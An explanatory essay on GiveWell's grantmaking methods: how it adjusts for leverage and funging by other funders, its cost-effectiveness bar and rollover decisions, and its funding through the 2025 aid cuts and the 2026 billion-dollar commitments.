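From 2014 to 2016, GiveWell made some corrections, such as halving the cost of the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets. These were scattered through the model and hard to check, so GiveWell replaced them with a single method for all its top charities. It illustrated the new method with a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. This causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved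 250 lives.

| Method | Calculation | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2011: count everyone's costs | $10,000 ÷ 1,000 | $10.00 |
| 2014 to 2016: count half of the government's costs | $7,500 ÷ 1,000 | $7.50 |
| From late 2017: count the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved | $5,000 ÷ 750 | $6.67 |

The second method halves the government's costs because the government's alternative was half as effective, at $20 per life instead of $10. A donor wants to know how many more people are alive because the charity spent its $5,000, and the third method comes closest to measuring that.

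But if the government would have bought the pills itself, the charity's $5,000 only frees $5,000 of government money, which saves 250 lives elsewhere, at $20 each. The program would look the same in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, the charity can expect to save 500 lives, at $10 each, and the leverage and the funging cancel out.

For real charities, GiveWell's adjustments in 2018 ranged from a modest penalty to a doubling:

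| Charity | Adjustment, compared with counting all costs equally | Share of costs borne by governments or drug companies |
|---|---|---|
| AMF | 0.8x | Small |
| Malaria Consortium | 0.98x | Small |
| GiveDirectly | 1x | None |
| Helen Keller International | 1.1x | About 25% |
| The END Fund | 1.3x | About 40% |
| Deworm the World | 1.4x | About 40% |
| Sightsavers | 1.6x | About 50% |
| SCI | 2x | About 60% |

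SCI gained most from this adjustment because others paid most of its programs' costs, including the cost of making donated drugs. If those resources would otherwise have done no good, SCI's 40% share of the costs would in effect have bought the whole program, and the adjustment would have been 2.5x. GiveWell assumed the resources would have done some good elsewhere, so the adjustment was smaller. It guessed very roughly that government money would otherwise do about 75% as much good as GiveDirectly's transfers.

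AMF's penalty reflected the larger number of funders that buy bednets. GiveWell estimated that without AMF's money, the next net distribution would have a 40% chance of going unfunded, compared with 70% for Malaria Consortium's program. This difference may have strongly affected the November 2018 allocation. If GiveWell had not changed the adjustments by then, removing them would put AMF at 9.1x and Malaria Consortium at 9.0x. AMF's lower multiple would then have come entirely from the adjustment for other funders, though AMF would still have had the weaker rating as an organization.

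### From Sokoto to Togo

GiveWell still uses this method, now with separate estimates for each place. In *The fungibility question*, GiveWell (2024) compared Malaria Consortium's program in Nigeria's Sokoto state with the same program in Togo. It thought that, without its funding, the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative (PMI) would have a 20% chance of paying for the program in Sokoto and a 65% chance in Togo. It estimated that the money these funders would have to divert does about 14% as much good in its other uses.

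These figures give a rough multiplier for each place. In Sokoto, GiveWell's dollar has an 80% chance of having its full effect and a 20% chance of only freeing a dollar worth 14% as much. The expected value is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.14), or about 0.83 of the full effect. For Togo, the expected value is 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.14), or about 0.44.

This simplification leaves out government spending and treats displaced money as worth the same fraction everywhere. It slightly overstates the effect in Togo, since 0.44 means a 56% cut and the largest cut in GiveWell's own model was 51%. The multipliers explain only part of the difference between Sokoto and Togo. GiveWell's final estimates were about 30x for Sokoto and 11x for Togo, a ratio of 2.7, while the multipliers alone would produce a ratio of 1.9. Without them, Sokoto would be at about 36x and Togo at about 25x. The rest of the difference comes from other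 inputs, such as the malaria death rate.

*Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) sets out GiveWell's full calculation for Burkina Faso. It measures benefits in units, each equal to the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Before any adjustment for other funders, $1 million for the program produces about 105,000 units. If the Global Fund or PMI would otherwise have paid, the grant frees their money for activities that produce about 15,000 units, 90,000 fewer. GiveWell put the chance of this at 50% and subtracted 45,000 units, a cut of 43%. The adjustment for leverage lowers the estimate by only 0.3%. It accounts for the government diverting about $118,000 in staff time and other resources from other work for each $1 million. The final estimate is 18x.

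The value of the displaced money rests on some evidence. GiveWell looked at how the Global Fund had reallocated unused money between 2017 and 2019, estimated the value of each use, and arrived at an average of 4.6x. The probabilities are much more a matter of judgment. A spreadsheet by GiveWell shows how it built them up, in percentage points:

| Consideration | Togo | Nigerian states where PMI works, such as Sokoto |
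|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25 | 25 |
| Malaria funding rose between the Global Fund's last two grant periods | +30 | 0 |
| PMI expanded its support in Nigeria | – | +10 |
| Needs will probably grow in 2024 to 2026 | −15 | −15 |
| Togo spent much of its malaria grant on its health system | +10 | – |
| Malaria Consortium's money mostly goes to a region that UNICEF supports | −5 | – |
| The Global Fund moves money around more than GiveWell had realized | +10 | +5 |
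| Other funders take Malaria Consortium into account | +20 | +20 |
| More funding leads to more room for funding | −10 | −10 |
| Nigeria may be relatively underfunded | 0 | −15 |
| **Chance that another funder would step in** | **65** | **20** |

The 20 points for funders who take Malaria Consortium into account have a factual basis, since some national malaria programs had subtracted the money they expected from the charity when they applied to the Global Fund. For Nigerian states without PMI support, the total was only 10%. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* explains, in connection with a January 2022 grant, that the Global Fund was unlikely to pay for the program in states outside its area of responsibility.

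### Checking the guesses

A reader of *The fungibility question*, Angelo Tomedi, asked why GiveWell had chosen 20% rather than 1%, 5% or 80%, and whether it was pulling the numbers "out of a hat". Chandler Brotak replied for GiveWell that the figures were "necessarily subjective guesses". Brotak said GiveWell needs a best guess to decide whether to make a grant, and that it publishes ranges to show how unsure it is. For Burkina Faso, the range for the cut was 23% to 64%, which would put the program anywhere from 24x down to 11x.

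The guesses matter more in some places than in others. With the rough multipliers above, raising Sokoto's probability from 20% to 35% would lower its estimate from 30x to about 25x, which is still excellent. Raising Togo's from 65% to 80% would lower its estimate from 11x to just under the 8x minimum GiveWell then required of its top charities. Ranges are more honest than single figures, as Tomedi suggested, but a range would not settle whether a program like Togo's met that minimum.

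One way to improve the guesses is to see what happened to programs that GiveWell or its charities decided not to fund. In *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016), GiveWell followed up on five net distributions that AMF had discussed in 2012 and 2013. In Nigeria, another funder stepped in almost immediately. Senegal's distribution was about six months late, and Sierra Leone's was six to nine months late, which pushed it into an Ebola outbreak. Togo's was at least 18 months late. Cameroon's was about three years late and, though funded, had still not happened when GiveWell wrote. One malaria expert thought worn-out nets there had probably contributed to a rise in cases in 2015.

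GiveWell took this as some evidence that AMF's nets do not simply replace other funders' nets. But all five places eventually found funding, so in most of them AMF's money would have provided earlier protection. In Togo, it would also have provided nets for areas that went without. A single probability that a program will "go unfunded" does not describe such delays well. The evidence is also limited, because there were only five cases and GiveWell had not established that a lack of money caused every delay.

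GiveWell has not yet repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In 2023 its staff spent several months looking for faults in their own research, and *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) lists GiveWell's limited knowledge of how it affects other funders among the problems. *Center for Global Development* (2024) describes a $197,000 grant to that think tank to ask health officials and other funders why they don't fund such apparently good programs. GiveWell also planned to look back at "close calls", programs it had nearly funded. But *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025) reported that most of this work had not begun. GiveWell had set it aside after the cuts to US aid, and rated its own progress at 5 out of 10.

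The cuts did provide a small test. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* reports that in April 2025 GiveWell put about $3.2 million into preparing malaria campaigns in six African countries where PMI had been due to pay. US funding resumed in time for the campaigns in all of them except Cameroon. GiveWell had made some of the grants recoverable, so its partners would return any unspent money if US funding resumed. This condition limits funging without requiring an estimate of how likely it is, but it works only if the other funder decides before the money is spent.

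GiveWell's recent grants also suggest that funging is a greater risk in the places that most need help. GiveWell (2025) saw a moderately high risk of displacing the Global Fund in Nampula, because it was Mozambique's highest-priority province for seasonal malaria drugs. But GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2025) judged other funders unlikely to cover the new districts in Chad where GiveWell paid to extend the program.

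The largest adjustment in absolute terms came in May 2026, when GiveWell directed $276 million to AMF for nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only about 46 million extra ones. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets. With the grant, the Fund expects to spend about the same amount on delivery alone. The grant costs about $3 for each net it buys and $6 for each additional net that reaches a household. GiveWell will provide roughly two-thirds of the money for the country's net campaigns, and it is unsure whether other funders will respond by spending less on malaria there, in these campaigns or in later ones.

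## 2021 to 2026: the cost-effectiveness bar and rollover funding

By 2021, more than a third of GiveWell's grant money was going to programs outside its list of top charities, so adding up those charities' gaps no longer showed how much GiveWell could use. GiveWell (2021) redefined room for more funding as the total funding needed for the opportunities it had found that met a minimum multiple of cash, which it called its bar. In its example, GiveWell finds three opportunities in a year: $5 million for malaria drugs in Chad at 8x, $5 million for malaria drugs in Burkina Faso at 8x, and $20 million for cash transfers in Nigeria at 1x. With a bar of 8x, its room for more funding is $10 million, although the charities could spend $30 million.

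GiveWell sets the bar by comparing the money it expects to raise with the opportunities it expects to find. It keeps the bar high when money is scarce. If it has more money than it can spend at the current bar, it can lower the bar, hold some of the money for a later year, or do both. It calls the held money *rollover funds*.

The plans of its largest donor, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since 2025), have had a strong influence on the bar.

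| Date | Open Philanthropy's plans for GiveWell's recommendations | GiveWell's bar |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $300 million for 2021, then $500 million a year | 8x, with some grants at 5x to 8x |
| July 2022 | $350 million for 2022 | 10x, up from 6x |
| November 2024 | $300 million over three years, with nothing promised afterwards | 10x, or 8x for top charities |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026 | 6x, down from 8x earlier in the year |

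### The 2021 rollover

In November 2021, GiveWell (2021) expected to have about $560 million for the year and to find $400 million of opportunities at 8x or better. It considered giving the other $160 million to GiveDirectly at 1x, lowering the bar, or waiting. It decided to spend about $50 million on opportunities at 5x to 8x and hold the remaining $110 million.

GiveWell thought it was short of researchers, not of good programs, and expected to find more opportunities at 5x or better within a few years. At 5x, $110 million would do as much good as $550 million in cash transfers. Diseases such as malaria tend to become less common over time, so money spent later on preventing them does less good per dollar. But even if opportunities became 10% less cost-effective every year, a 5x opportunity would take about 15 years to fall to 1x (5 × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 1.03). GiveWell considered a 10% annual decline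 implausibly fast after accounting for investment returns.

The 15-year figure applies only if the alternative is worth 1x. If GiveWell could have spent the money immediately at 3x, waiting for a 5x opportunity would have lost its advantage after about five years. Passing up a 5x program makes sense only if GiveWell later finds a better one. An 8x program found a year later would still be worth 7.2x after a 10% decline. The argument therefore depended mostly on how quickly GiveWell's researchers could find such programs.

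GiveWell rolled over only Open Philanthropy's money, because coordinating with one large donor was easier and Open Philanthropy could earn more on its investments than GiveWell could. Open Philanthropy kept the money in its own accounts, with a binding commitment to spend it on GiveWell's recommendations.

Gifts from other donors still added to the rollover, because GiveWell spent them first and used Open Philanthropy's money to fill the remaining gaps. In the 2021 forecast, GiveWell planned to spend $450 million, with $260 million coming from other donors and $190 million from Open Philanthropy's $300 million. If someone gave another $1,000 to a top charity other than GiveDirectly, Open Philanthropy would normally need to spend $1,000 less that year, and the rollover would grow by $1,000. The same was true if the donor gave directly to the charity without telling GiveWell, because GiveWell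 checked the charities' accounts.

The extra $1,000 would not reduce Open Philanthropy's total contribution. Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, explained that Open Philanthropy had announced its planned amounts in advance partly to prevent such reductions, and would not change them in response to modest changes in what others gave. A donor's gift would be delayed but would still mostly add to the total. GiveWell suggested GiveDirectly to donors who cared more about speed than about doing the most good.

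### The case for giving cash instead

GiveDirectly objected publicly. Its managing director, Joe Huston, said GiveWell was "thinking too small", according to *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (Beasley, 2021), an article on the development news site Devex. He argued that GiveWell was underestimating what would be lost by waiting, overestimating how much better it would spend the money later, and ignoring the views of people living in poverty. He also worried that donors would take GiveWell's decision as a sign that there were few good opportunities. GiveDirectly had an interest in the outcome, though Huston said it had not expected any of the money.

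Stephanie Stojanovic, GiveWell's director of development, replied that spending money quickly mattered less than spending it where it would do the most good. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of nonprofit accounting, defended the decision. He told Devex that many organizations either rush to commit a windfall or quietly keep it, and that GiveWell deserved credit for explaining what it was doing.

GiveWell called GiveDirectly one of the best charities it had found, but expected to find programs several times better within a few years. It said its estimate for cash transfers might be too low because the transfers might prevent more child deaths than it had assumed, go to poorer or larger households, or benefit neighbours who received nothing.

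In November 2024, GiveWell raised its estimate, concluding that GiveDirectly's program was three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously thought. If that was already true in 2021, giving cash immediately, the alternative GiveWell rejected, was worth 3x to 4x rather than 1x. With opportunities declining by 10% a year, a 5x program would fall to 4x in about two years and to 3x in about five. Waiting a year for a 5x program would still have been slightly better than giving cash immediately, but the decision would have been much closer than GiveWell believed.

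### The reversal in 2022

By July 2022, GiveWell had found up to $750 million of possible grants at 6x or better but now expected to raise only $500 million to $600 million (GiveWell, 2022). Stock markets had fallen, and Open Philanthropy had cut its planned contribution for the year from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell therefore planned to raise its bar from 6x to 10x. It also disclosed that it had rolled over "substantially less" than $110 million, because it had miscalculated how much money was coming in and going out.

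Huston had doubted that GiveWell would find much better uses for the money. GiveWell's new list of possible grants suggests that it did, and sooner than it had expected. But the sudden change hurt programs between 6x and 10x. A 7x program that qualified for funding in the spring no longer did in July, even if the program itself hadn't changed. GiveWell also expected to pause investigations of programs clearly below the new bar. One reader of the announcement complained of "whiplash". GiveWell later decided that it had drawn "unnecessary attention" to the rollover.

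The bar also became part of the definition of a top charity. Under GiveWell's criteria of August 2022, a top charity must run a program that meets four conditions:

- GiveWell has supported the program for at least a year, with one grant of at least $10 million or several totalling at least $20 million.
- The program is very likely to have a significant effect, as opposed to having a small chance of an enormous one.
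- The case for funding it usually rests on its direct benefits, not on what GiveWell might learn from it.
- It has funding gaps that meet GiveWell's current bar.

GiveWell removed GiveDirectly from the list because it did not meet the last condition. It also removed four deworming programs, because it saw only a small chance that deworming greatly increases people's later income. Those programs could still receive grants from the new All Grants Fund, which GiveWell set up for donors willing to support less certain programs. Under the 2015 system, every top charity had received a minimum grant, even one whose program was worth only 1x, but now a charity could lose its place on the list because GiveWell had raised the bar.

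### The forecasts for 2025

In 2021, GiveWell also published forecasts up to 2025, but warned that it had little confidence in them. It predicted that in 2025 it would have $960 million available and find $1.5 billion of funding needs. By December 2022 it no longer expected to direct $1 billion a year by 2025, and in April 2023 it thought it might raise from $300 million to $1 billion that year.

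The result fell within that range. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows that GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million to charities from February 2025 to January 2026. The amount raised was about a third less than the 2021 forecast of money available. The $427 million is harder to compare with the $1.5 billion because it measures spending rather than the funding opportunities GiveWell found. The forecasts also appear to have included opportunities down to about 5x, whereas GiveWell entered 2025 with a bar of 8x for top charities and 10x for other programs.

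GiveWell raised $189 million more than it directed mainly because it had changed when it spends donations. It had previously tried to grant all the money it raised within the same year. In November 2024, it announced that it would instead start each year with enough money for all of that year's grants. It began 2025 with $413 million in donations, pledges and investment income, which covered nearly all the grants it approved. Much of the money it raised in 2025 was therefore available for later grants.

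GiveWell wanted to avoid another year like 2022. Investigating a grant often takes months, and charities plan several years ahead, so both GiveWell and the charities waste work if the bar changes in the meantime. GiveWell also no longer counted on funding from Open Philanthropy, whose latest $300 million it described as an "exit grant".

GiveWell compared two ways of spending $200 million. At 5x, or very roughly $15,000 per life saved, the money would prevent about 13,000 deaths, compared with about 26,000 at 10x, or about $7,500 per life. The example supports holding money only if GiveWell keeps finding enough opportunities at 10x. GiveWell accepted that it might be wrong about this, and said it would reconsider if it raised much more than expected or if its new programs turned out no better than existing ones.

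The policy exempts donations to the Top Charities Fund, which GiveWell expects to commit in the quarter after it receives them. But when that fund is too small to cover all the grants to top charities, GiveWell pays for the rest with money that has fewer restrictions. An extra donation to the fund then only frees some of that money, which GiveWell may not spend until later.

### The 2025 aid cuts

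In early 2025, the US government froze and then cut much of its foreign aid. GiveWell starts measuring a funding gap by estimating what other funders will pay, and for many programs nobody knew that any more. In a December podcast, GiveWell (2025) described poor information as perhaps its biggest challenge of the year. Two of its teams worked out which diseases, countries and programs would matter most if all foreign aid disappeared, so that GiveWell would know where to look as the actual cuts became clear.

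GiveWell could respond fastest on malaria, where it already had cost-effectiveness models and close relationships with charities that could tell it which campaigns were at risk. If the charities waited for a US decision before preparing to hand out preventive drugs, they might miss the rainy season, but if they prepared and the money never came, they would have wasted their reserves. GiveWell spared them this choice with grants that April to prepare campaigns and with some guarantees, which it often did not have to pay in full.

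GiveWell had no models or relationships in HIV. The United States had been spending about $6 billion a year on the disease, compared with $1 billion to $2 billion on malaria, and had covered many of the best programs. GiveWell had therefore seen little room for its own money and done little research on HIV.

The size of the gap that a funding cut leaves above GiveWell's bar depends on which programs lose money as well as on how much is cut. If the remaining funders protect the best programs, the programs that lose money may be ones GiveWell would not have funded. Teryn Maddox, GiveWell's director of research, thought this had broadly happened with malaria. With HIV, the US government had signalled that it would give less priority to groups such as sex workers and men who have sex with men. These groups are among those at highest risk, so even a small cut to their services could leave a gap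 that would be very cost-effective to fill.

GiveWell made 25 grants totalling $53 million in direct response to the cuts, about 12% of what it directed that year. More than half went to malaria prevention. But overall funding for its top charities fell from $302 million to $125 million. GiveWell attributed the fall to the charities' specific needs in 2025, not to doubts about their programs.

### A billion dollars a year

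GiveWell (2026) expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its research staff has more than doubled in two years, to over 80 people. In July, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported that GiveWell had lowered its bar from 8x to 6x earlier in the year. This change might lead to about $90 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made. GiveWell says it sets the bar at the level above which it expects to be able to fund everything, and that most of its programs are well above 6x.

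GiveWell now describes the bar as 6 times its "benchmark", which no longer matches its estimate for cash transfers. When it raised that estimate in 2024, it kept the old figure as its unit so that multiples from different years would remain comparable. If the 2024 estimate still holds, cash is worth 3 to 4 times the benchmark, and a program at the bar does 1.5 to 2 times as much good as cash.

The lower bar also weakens the case for holding money in 2025. If GiveWell turned down a 7x program that year to save for something better, and then spent the money on a 6x program in 2026, the delay did no good. But GiveWell could not have known in 2025 how much its largest donor would give the following year.

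GiveWell's largest grant ever, $276 million for AMF's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (GiveWell, 2026), is more than all the room for more funding it found in 2020. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million of that grant (Coefficient Giving, 2026). GiveWell has also promised up to $214 million for malaria vaccines, according to Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries (Gavi, 2026).

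In 2013, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) lost GiveWell's recommendation because it could not find uses for a few million dollars quickly enough. AMF now says in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, or roughly $670 million to $830 million a year. It has raised about $1.1 billion in its history. Even if AMF's estimate is right, GiveWell would count only the part that meets its cost-effectiveness bar after allowing for nets that other funders would have bought.

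Coefficient Giving first committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, then raised this to $1 billion in July. On November 30, it announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's general grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). These commitments total $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

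Its main reason for spending sooner is that it expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more to such programs in the coming years. Suppose funders can afford only programs at 6x or better this year, but everything down to 4x in two years. Moving a dollar from that later year to this one would fund a program just below 6x instead of one at 4x. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use much larger sums. Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) adds that advanced AI might make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later.

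This reverses Karnofsky's 2016 guess that money saved for later would do more good than an immediate gift to the top charities. It is also risky. Coefficient Giving warned in July that much of the future money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive. If it doesn't, charities that expanded because of these commitments could face a drop in funding like GiveWell's in 2022.

Coefficient Giving also wants its own bar to match GiveWell's. In July, it lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing to what it thought was roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. As long as GiveWell is turning down programs at 5x while Coefficient Giving funds others at 4.5x, moving money to GiveWell would do more good. Coefficient Giving therefore expects that GiveWell's bar will fall further, that its own bar will rise, or that it will give GiveWell a larger share of its money.

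Some of the new malaria money will go through the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programs. The partnership will start with $55 million, according to the Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026). It will fund only malaria programs that meet GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar, in a small number of badly affected countries. As with any earmarked gift, the money's effect will depend partly on whether the Global Fund moves its own money elsewhere in response.

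By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, well short of the $1 billion it had set aside for the year. Reid still expects GiveWell to keep finding more good opportunities than it can fund. *How We’re Scaling Our Impact* (2026) promises that GiveWell will advise donors to give elsewhere if it can no longer use additional donations cost-effectively.
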